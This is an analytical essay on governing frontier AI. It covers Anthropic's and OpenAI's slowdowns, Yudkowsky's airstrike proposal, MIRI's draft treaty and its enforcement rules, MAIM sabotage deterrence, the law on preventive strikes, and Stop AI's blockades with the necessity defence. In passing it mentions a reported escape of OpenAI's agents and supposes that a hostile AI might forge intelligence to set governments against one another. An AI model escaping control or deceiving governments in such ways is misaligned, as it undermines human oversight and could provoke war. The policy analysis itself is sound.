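### What the companies have done since

On 30 November, Amodei called for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

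Häggström had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day waits. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about the extra time Amodei said could make a large difference.

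Outsiders also have trouble checking what Anthropic has done. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's own documents are the only evidence of both the original training date and the delay. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts. Embedded evaluators could help, and METR has begun this work. But Mowshowitz thinks the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

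In a proposal published the same day, OpenAI says AI companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods improve. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. It had suspended training of its most capable models in September, which set it back against competitors, and complains that a company that slows down alone can't tell whether others are doing the same. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

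### Do these plans answer the objection to acting alone?

A company needs nobody's permission to slow itself down. If it has misjudged the danger, it loses money and perhaps its lead, but it can speed up again. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to worry about a company that builds a dangerous system, because everyone bears the consequences and they may be irreversible. So Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's suspension are unobjectionable, though neither gives rivals much assurance without outside checks.

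Shared limits do more, because they can make the first premise of the build-first argument false for everyone at once. If one party can verify that the others are waiting, it loses its reason to hurry. But a single important holdout can ruin such an agreement, and the US and Chinese governments have both sounded like holdouts.

An agreement among companies would also leave most people without a say. The companies' leaders know one another, read the same research and profit from the same technology, so their agreement on a limit is weak evidence that the limit is right. Amodei's proposal is better in this respect because it relies on law. He wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, with the power to block their training or release. Legislators can be wrong too, but voters can remove them and courts can review what they do.

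Neither company proposes to stop. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, which would remove the first reason. If Amodei would still oppose it, then the prospect of others building AI isn't Anthropic's only reason for building it, and he has to justify the risk by the benefits and his confidence in his own company's methods.

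## Using military force to uphold a ban on AI

A company that slows its own AI development can't stop a foreign rival from continuing. People who want to ban superintelligence everywhere therefore have to say what governments should do if a country builds it anyway. In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that governments should be willing to destroy the data centre being used, a position critics often cite against him.

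### The *TIME* article

Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (*TIME*, 29 March) that he hadn't signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, states would track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, then lower the cap as training methods improved.

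Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

The article reached a wide audience, and a reporter raised it at a White House briefing. Many people shortened the proposal to "bombing data centres" or even "nuking data centres". Futurism wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", which was Futurism's own phrase. He had not proposed a campaign against existing data centres or the use of nuclear weapons, and he had not asked private people to attack anything.

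But some critics objected to what Yudkowsky had actually written. A defender described the airstrike as an ordinary way to enforce a treaty, since force stands behind many laws. A critic replied that the sentence concerned a country that had never joined the treaty, so the strike wouldn't punish a broken promise. Yudkowsky had also ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, which readers can find alarming without misquoting him.

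### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky restated his position in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He accepts that law rests on force, but thinks most people rightly distinguish a government that jails tax evaders from a bandit. In a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources under rules that people can learn, so someone who pays her taxes knows that the police won't shoot her over them. He wants a ban on superintelligence to work the same way, with force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

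He argues that the ban would have to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in any other country. For the same reason, he argues, an individual's attack on one company would achieve nothing. He also wants governments to state their intentions bluntly. On one view of the history, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite warnings as a sign that it wouldn't fight, and Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990.

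His example of a holdout is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats tell it that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but doesn't think that risk should prevent the strike.

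A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it. Governments can be capricious, and some routinely exempt themselves from their own rules. The reader pointed to the English Civil War, in which Parliament claimed to be defending established law against the king.

Yudkowsky's comparison with taxation also doesn't show that predictable force is lawful. Parliament can tax people who voted against the tax, because they live under its authority, but Iceland isn't under the authority of the United States and China. Those two countries could warn Iceland clearly and still have no legal right to use force against it.

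### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has since turned the idea into articles of a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those using more than 10^22. About 30 models had already used more than 10^25 by 2025, so the limit is well below what leading companies use now. It is low because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system.

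Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to move them to a monitored site. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, so the rule makes it slow to break the ban with unregistered chips. But they could perform 10^22 in about a week, so an unregistered cluster could carry out a run that should have been monitored, and inspectors would need another way to detect it.

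The agreement also restricts research, because better methods would let people train the same system with fewer chips. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^23 in ten years, a tenth of the limit.

Article XII, on enforcement, lets a member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, is trying to build superintelligence or imminently intends to. These actions include cyber operations, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. They must be necessary and proportionate, and normally come only after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state that acts must publicly explain its purpose and its targets, say what would make it stop, and stop when that happens. It may not seize territory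 or overthrow a government.

These limits rebut the charge that MIRI wants force by any available means, but they have two weaknesses. First, a state may skip the peaceful steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and people who think superintelligence is near will probably put every suspected project in that category. Second, the executive council that judges whether a strike was justified acts by consensus and at first consists of the United States and China. If the United States bombed a data centre by mistake, it could apparently block a finding against itself.

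Another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book and is better on this point. Its council has 15 members, ten of them elected, and decides by majority, so other countries could outvote the one that attacked. The other version's smaller council can act faster and may suit the two powers whose consent matters most, but it gives other countries less reason to see the use of force as lawful.

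A member may leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Some governments may be reluctant to join because a country that does can never fully regain the position of one that didn't.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still conceded in the July conference version of their paper that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. MIRI expects the United States and China to approach it in stages, starting with voluntary promises and channels between officials, then moving to notice of large training runs and finally to binding limits. The hotline that the two countries have agreed on for AI incidents resembles one of the early stages.

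### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also restrain one another without agreeing to a ban. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

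If one state races to build superintelligence, it may lose control of the system and endanger every country, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in both cases, so a government that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. This deterrence doesn't depend on states believing in extinction, because fear of a rival's success is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already approaching this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, open data centres to some scrutiny, and build them far from cities.

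The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula for how much a state would have to gain before a nuclear first strike became worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

In this formula, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, I is the loss from acting itself, and V* is the gain needed to break even. If I is 1 and D is 100, the gain must be about 12 when the chance of disarming the enemy is 90%, and 910 when the chance is 10%. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make it much safer for both sides to wait.

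Under the paper's assumptions, the loser of an AI race has no such weapon. The winner dominates everyone else if it can control its system, and otherwise everyone is ruined, including the winner. Because waiting is no longer safe, each side is under pressure to race.

A credible threat of sabotage could restore some of the missing deterrent, but it has to work before the rival finishes. A saboteur therefore has to guess what an unfinished project will become, whereas a state retaliating for a nuclear attack has already seen the attack happen. The risk of a mistake grows with the number of states able to act, since any one of them could wrongly sabotage a harmless project, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

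Deterrence also requires each side to believe that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes. The paper describes escalation as a serious drawback of deterrence, but points out that an unrestrained race may also lead to war. It predicts that any such arrangement would be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving, though the delay would still give researchers more time to work on safety.

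MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that deterrence isn't enough because some powerful people find the prize of building AI so attractive that no threat will stop them, so the countries that want to survive must make the project impossible. Its model is a wartime alliance between rivals, such as the one between Churchill and Stalin. This approach is consistent with MIRI's view of the danger, but it makes actual attacks more likely than successful deterrence would, because the coalition has to physically stop opponents it can't deter.

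### Could a strike start a nuclear war?

The danger of escalation depends mainly on which country's data centre is targeted. A coalition that included the United States and China could put enormous pressure on a small country without attacking it, but a threat of force against a large nuclear power may not be believable.

One critic of the *TIME* article imagined Xi Jinping threatening to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at below 1%. Giving in would invite further ultimatums, and American leaders would probably speed up their AI research and hide it better. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or start a war that might turn nuclear.

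Yudkowsky can answer that his proposal called for a joint policy of the great powers and plenty of warning, and that Xi's ultimatum involves neither. This answer works if all the great powers join. If one stays out, the others are in a situation much like the critic's example, however carefully they word the warning.

The stakes can still justify a dangerous strike in principle. Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 5 billion people, which amounts to 250 million expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by slightly more than three percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. Counting future generations would lower that threshold, provided civilisation could recover from the war.

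The three points are easy to reach for someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and who thinks this data centre is the only site violating an otherwise effective ban. They are not easy to reach for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects another country to finish the same work a year later. As with private norm-breaking, a high P(doom) doesn't settle the question, because the strike also has to remove the danger rather than move it elsewhere.

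The same critic pointed out that governments alarmed enough to risk nuclear war would also be alarmed enough to try other things, such as spending trillions on making AI safe or cutting a holdout off from chips and the internet. The risk from AI would then probably be lower than it is now, which would weaken the case for a strike. MIRI's list of earlier steps partly answers this objection, but only if the coalition has time to take them.

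### Acting on uncertain evidence

Large training runs are easier to find than most secret projects because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues propose combining records of chip sales with satellite images, inspections and whistleblower reports. They think intelligence agencies would probably detect a big project, but admit that a few researchers using ordinary hardware might go unnoticed.

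Locating a data center doesn't reveal whether a company is using its chips to train a new model or to run an old one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines, and that a lead of several months might be enough to provoke a strike. It leaves open whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war.

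The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how badly such judgements can go. The governments behind it said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles. A hostile AI system might also forge evidence of a secret data centre to set governments against one another, a risk that didn't exist in Iraq.

Inspections could prevent some of these mistakes. The draft agreement would require a member to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Countries outside the agreement would have no such duty. The coalition would therefore know least about sites in those countries, where it would be most likely to consider force.

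### When is a threat imminent?

International lawyers distinguish a pre-emptive strike, which aims to stop an imminent attack, from a preventive one, which aims at a danger that might develop later. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels. In December 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show that its need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation" and that it had done nothing excessive. Britain accepted the test but said it had met it.

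The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Article 51 protects the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state may never strike first, while others think the *Caroline* test still applies. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general took the second view, saying that a state could act alone against an imminent attack but should take a more distant threat to the Security Council.

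Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and say that self-defence against superintelligence may require "pre-emptive actions". Under the *Caroline* test, most of these would be preventive, because no attack would be imminent. The owners of a half-built data centre probably don't intend to attack anyone. Even if they were a day from finishing, an accident that killed foreigners wouldn't be an armed attack in the usual sense. States can also plead necessity when they face a grave and imminent peril, but this plea can't excuse aggression.

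A short AI timeline makes the danger more imminent, but by less than one might expect, because a government would have to know that the particular project it targeted was close to a dangerous system. A general forecast that somebody will build one by 2028 doesn't show that.

Defenders of a strike can reply that Webster's test for self-defense suits conventional military threats better than superintelligence. A superintelligence may be impossible to fight once it exists, so the last chance to act may come before anything that looks like an attack. Israel used similar reasoning in 1981 to justify bombing Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor.

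On 7 June that year, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel said the reactor was for making bombs and that it had to strike before the reactor was running, because a later attack would spread radioactive material over the city. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Iraq, unlike Israel, had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had accepted inspections.

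The strike on Osirak may also have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the strike had pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but had also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years after the strike, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. A strike on a data centre could likewise delay one project while convincing the government behind it to start another in secret.

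The strike on Iraq didn't lead to a wider war, and neither did Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected Syrian reactor. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so both cases are poor guides to what would follow a strike on Russia or North Korea.

### States that never signed

Treaties normally bind only the states that accept them. The coalition could lawfully extend the ban to other states if the Security Council ordered every country to obey it, since the Council's binding decisions apply to all UN members. But Russia, France and Britain could each veto that order, as could the United States and China. MIRI's draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps that should usually come before force, but doesn't require the Council's approval.

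The same critic of the *TIME* article gave the example of Uganda building an AI system to find a cure for a disease. In the example, countries with which Uganda had no agreement would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would leave Uganda little room to explain itself, because it assumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. It also denies countries outside the treaty any chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

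One of the article's defenders replied with a different example, in which the United States was developing a germ that killed everyone it infected, while insisting that it would infect only terrorists. He thought other countries would have a right to attack the laboratories if diplomacy failed. Another participant, asked to apply this to AI, agreed that China and Russia could strike an American data centre if they had signed an agreement and the United States had refused to sign it.

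This answer is at least consistent, and it is right that a country can't claim to be minding its own business while endangering everyone else. But the example assumes that everyone can see what the germ would do. Governments disagree about superintelligence, and those that stay out may do so because they think the danger is small. The coalition would be using force to settle a scientific dispute as well as to stop a threat. It could make this fairer by offering holdouts a vote, a share of the benefits of safe AI, and a chance to challenge the evidence. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure, but the council keeps the real power.

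### What nuclear non-proliferation can and can't show

Some critics think nobody could enforce a ban without a worldwide tyranny. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* answers that people in the 1940s and 1950s said much the same about nuclear weapons. States slowed the spread of those weapons without giving the International Atomic Energy Agency control over everyone's daily life, and the United States and Soviet Union cooperated although they hated each other. Most people would hardly notice a law against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips to build an illegal data centre.

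The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation shows that rivals can restrain a dangerous technology together, but not that they can stop it completely. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, then left and built them. Non-proliferation can succeed reasonably well despite these four failures, but if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, a ban on superintelligence might fail completely after just one.

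The treaty also let five countries keep the weapons they had and was meant to stop others from getting them. MIRI acknowledges that its own plan is different, because it would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building something that doesn't exist yet. This is fairer than exempting a few countries, but it requires the strongest states to give up more.

North Korea is an awkward precedent for Yudkowsky's example. After leaving the treaty, it tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions, which Scher and colleagues admit didn't stop it. The great powers never bombed its reactors. They might be more willing to bomb a data centre if they believed it threatened their own survival, but fear of a wider war has protected North Korea so far.

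Other precedents in the draft include the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges reported in 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes use force to delay a technology they fear, but not that doing so is lawful. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

A ban on AI also requires a different kind of surveillance from nuclear controls. Inspectors can look for uranium because it is a physical material, but to stop the development of better algorithms, governments must monitor what people know and what they are working on. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track their job changes, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that perhaps 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.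 Watching only the company researchers would be very far from watching everybody. But if a dangerous system needed less computing each year, the authorities would have to watch more people and smaller machines to maintain the same protection.

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the current path carries a greater one. They may be right, since a government with unrestricted AI could watch its citizens far more closely than any chip inspector could. Still, people who agree to a law against giant data centres haven't agreed to every extension that officials later consider necessary.

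### Naming an existential threat

Securitisation theory studies how a political problem becomes an emergency. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Someone with influence says that something people value, such as the nation, faces an existential threat, and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that the public would otherwise reject. If the audience doesn't, the speaker has made only a securitising move, the theory's term for the attempt.

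Yudkowsky made a move of this kind in his article. He named humanity as the thing in danger and asked governments to treat some large computers as they might treat a secret weapons plant. Most governments didn't accept the move in 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues made a different move when they called superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security". They too warned of losing control of AI, but they also said that states were in danger from one another.

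Rival nations have a reason to cooperate if AI endangers all of humanity, but a government may decide to build its own first if the danger is another nation's AI. A campaigner who persuades officials that superintelligence is powerful enough to justify airstrikes can't be sure whether they will try to stop it or race to build it.

Securitisation theory was developed to study what happens when people accept that a threat is real, not to judge whether it is. Its founders generally preferred to return problems to ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and governments have to explain themselves. That preference is hard to apply to a danger that may leave no time for argument. Rita Floyd argues that securitisation is morally justified only if, among other conditions, the threat is real and the emergency measures have a reasonable chance of success.

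MIRI's draft includes some ordinary political procedures, such as publishing the reasons for each strike and holding a conference every three years to review the agreement. But the emergency has no fixed end date. The ban would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The council that held the emergency powers would also decide when to relax the rules.

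## Civil disobedience and the necessity defence

Campaigners who can't persuade governments to ban superintelligence sometimes break a minor law to press for a ban. Civil disobedience is nonviolent law-breaking meant to change law or policy. Unlike fraud or secret sabotage, it is done openly, and the people who do it usually stay to be arrested.

### What makes disobedience civil

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that appeals to the majority's sense of justice. He thought that protesters who accept the legal consequences show that they still respect the legal system as a whole. Martin Luther King Jr. had written from jail in 1963 that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do it openly and be willing to accept the penalty.

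These conditions remove several objections to norm-breaking. A protester who blocks a doorway under her own name deceives nobody. The prospect of jail gives her a reason to be sure of her judgement before she acts, and a court reviews it afterwards. Her blockade is also easy to reverse if she is wrong about AI, since the police can clear it in minutes.

Scholars have disputed whether civil disobedience must be public, nonviolent and accompanied by a willingness to accept punishment. Announcing a blockade in advance lets the police prevent it, so some think it is enough to admit responsibility afterwards. Joseph Raz didn't make nonviolence part of his definition. The historian Howard Zinn saw no reason to accept punishment for a justified act, and Candice Delmas has argued that even covert disobedience can be right, as when people secretly helped others escape from slavery. Those people could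 see that their actions were working, whereas a secret saboteur of AI research can't see this and also gives up the outside check that openness provides.

### The blockades at OpenAI

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. The offices were closed that day, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police officers told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain.

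The defendants included Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's co-founder Sam Kirchner, and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years. They admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial to draw attention to their cause. Kaufmyn told reporters that they saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and asked what anyone else would do if they believed that.

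Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The defence team also wanted Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, and one of its members served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event. A court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

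Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her, but in June 2026 the jury convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail, which credits reduced to seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail on 14 August.

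It is unclear from press reports whether Begert let the jurors consider necessity. The Israeli news site ynet wrote in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) that the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests that they heard the argument in some form. Russell's testimony also suggests this, though it could also have helped to show that Kaufmyn's beliefs were sincere. In Musk's civil lawsuit against OpenAI that spring, a federal judge had barred Russell from discussing extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

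The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". That seems a harsh description of sitting outside a closed office, although a chained door could be dangerous to anyone still inside. *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that a human rights group condemned the sentence as punishment for peaceful protest.

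David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports direct action, suggested that people might one day see Kaufmyn as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*). But Parks disobeyed the segregation rule she was protesting, while Kaufmyn does not object to trespass law. Stop AI objects to the absence of a law, so its members can only break an unrelated one. Lawyers call this indirect civil disobedience, and judges are especially unwilling to excuse it.

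### Protest within the law

PauseAI probably gets less attention by staying within the law, since a march is less newsworthy than an arrest. But people who would lose a job or a visa over a conviction can take part, and legislators can meet its members without seeming to reward law-breaking. Its members also avoid court orders to stay away from the companies they are protesting against.

Some lawful protests are still extreme. On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He demanded that Amodei meet him, acknowledge the danger of extinction and call for an end to the technology's development. He had received no answer when he stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". The same month, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to commit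 to halt work on the most advanced models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week and Sheremet after just over two, without getting the commitment.

A hunger strike on a public pavement need not break any law, and the person most likely to be hurt has chosen the risk. One can object that it puts improper pressure on its target, because a chief executive who refuses the striker's demands may feel responsible for a death. The strikes count against the charge that fear of AI is only marketing, since people rarely starve themselves to promote a product, but they don't show that the fear is justified.

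### What the necessity defence requires

The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction on the defence, requires a defendant to prove that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to someone and had no adequate legal alternative. She must also prove that she neither created a greater danger than the one she avoided nor contributed substantially to the emergency. Finally, she must show that she believed the act was necessary and that a reasonable person would have believed so too.

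Federal courts also require a reasonable expectation that the act would directly avert the harm. According to the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, a federal judge in the western states can keep the defence from the jury unless the evidence, read as favourably as possible to the defendant, supports every element.

Anyone who plans a protest will find it hard to prove that there was an emergency. On 30 April 2026, a California appeals court ruled in *People v. Hsiung* against a co-founder of an animal rights group who had led activists onto poultry farms. Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that the judges thought months of preparation, including legal advice and training, undermined his claim that he had no choice. Acting openly and carefully, which helps make disobedience civil, can therefore weaken a necessity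 defence.

Kaufmyn faced the same difficulty. She estimated that extinction was possible within one to three years, so nothing in particular was due to happen on that Saturday. Reichstadter said that humanity was being pushed towards a cliff and that "no one knows how close that edge is". This uncertainty may be a good reason for lawmakers to stop the companies early, but it makes an emergency on a particular day harder to show.

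Many protesters lose the necessity defence because they had lawful alternatives. In *Hsiung*, the defendant could have used a state procedure for reporting animal cruelty, and there was no evidence that he had tried it. California judges have recognised an exception when there is no time to go to the authorities or when doing so "would be futile" (wording quoted by the California Court of Appeal in *P. v. Pettway CA3*). Judges usually distinguish between having no lawful way to be heard and having been heard without success, so a protester who expects AGI within two years may not qualify for the exception, though she will naturally think that she does.

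Courts in Washington state took some time to settle this question in climate cases. When five activists stood trial there for a blockade, the judge let experts testify but then told jurors to disregard the testimony because he thought the activists had lawful options. Seattle Weekly reported that one juror said afterwards that the jury would definitely have acquitted if allowed to consider necessity.

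Ken Ward was one of five activists who temporarily shut down oil pipelines in October 2016. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2019 because the trial judge had excluded all his evidence on necessity, as Legal Newsline reported in *Environmental activist's conviction overturned*. But in 2021 the state's Supreme Court ruled against a pastor who had blocked a railway, holding that protesters have reasonable legal alternatives even when their earlier efforts have failed.

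Protesters who claim necessity now have more legal alternatives to account for. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, as AP reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a San Francisco court to intervene, citing the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and later incidents. The suit came after Kaufmyn sat down outside OpenAI, but a judge could cite it as a legal alternative when the next person does the same. Even Stop AI has begun demonstrating at San Francisco's City Hall because, as Kaufmyn put it, the legislators inside are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

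Protesters find it hardest to show that their act would avert the harm. Closing a pipeline valve at least stops the oil for a time. Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's closed office stopped very little, and even on a working day the staff could have worked from home while rival companies carried on. The group hoped to prevent extinction through publicity, which works only if voters and legislators then decide to act. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, partly because such protests achieve nothing unless lawmakers decide to act. The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, but protesters face the same difficulty there.

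The size of the catastrophe doesn't help a defendant whose blockade wouldn't reduce the risk. This limits the argument on proportion, which looks like the easiest element because chaining a door is trivial compared with human extinction. Similarly, a jury might agree that a reasonable person would fear AI, given how many experts do, but still doubt that a reasonable person would think chaining the door was necessary.

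Protesters still have one narrower argument after *Hsiung*. Simpson, a lawyer writing for farm owners, notes that the court reversed two of the convictions because the jury should have heard that the defendant honestly but wrongly believed that necessity made his trespass lawful. Such a belief, if held in good faith, can be a defence to trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of the charges on which a jury convicted Kaufmyn six weeks later. It doesn't excuse the simpler offence of refusing to leave.

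### Why some protesters go free

Courts often acquit protesters for reasons that have little to do with necessity. Two of the activists who shut down pipelines in 2016 went on trial in Minnesota, where the judge dismissed the charges because prosecutors hadn't proved that the pair caused any damage. One told Legal Newsline (*Focus switches to climate activist pastor allowed to present necessity defense*) that she was relieved but disappointed not to have had the trial they hoped for.

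British juries have sometimes been more sympathetic. In 2019 a London jury cleared two activists, including Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, after they argued necessity, according to Common Dreams' *'Huge Moment for Justice'* (2019). On 25 November 2026 another jury cleared five of the group's activists of conspiring to smash windows at Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026).

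Juries don't give reasons, so these verdicts don't show that the jurors thought the legal conditions were met. They may have doubted the prosecution's evidence, or they may have thought the defendants were legally guilty but acquitted them because they didn't want them punished. The second possibility, jury nullification, may be an AI protester's best hope in court, but it depends on persuading the particular jury, and an acquittal sets no precedent for later defendants.

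### Do radical tactics help the moderates?

The main thing a blockade can achieve is publicity, so its success depends largely on whether it wins people over. The more extreme part of a movement, which researchers call its radical flank, might help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by damaging the whole movement's reputation.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a movement's radical groups affect support for its moderate ones in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the other group's tactics or aims were more or less radical. Participants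 supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect. The contrast made the moderates seem less radical, and participants then identified with them more.

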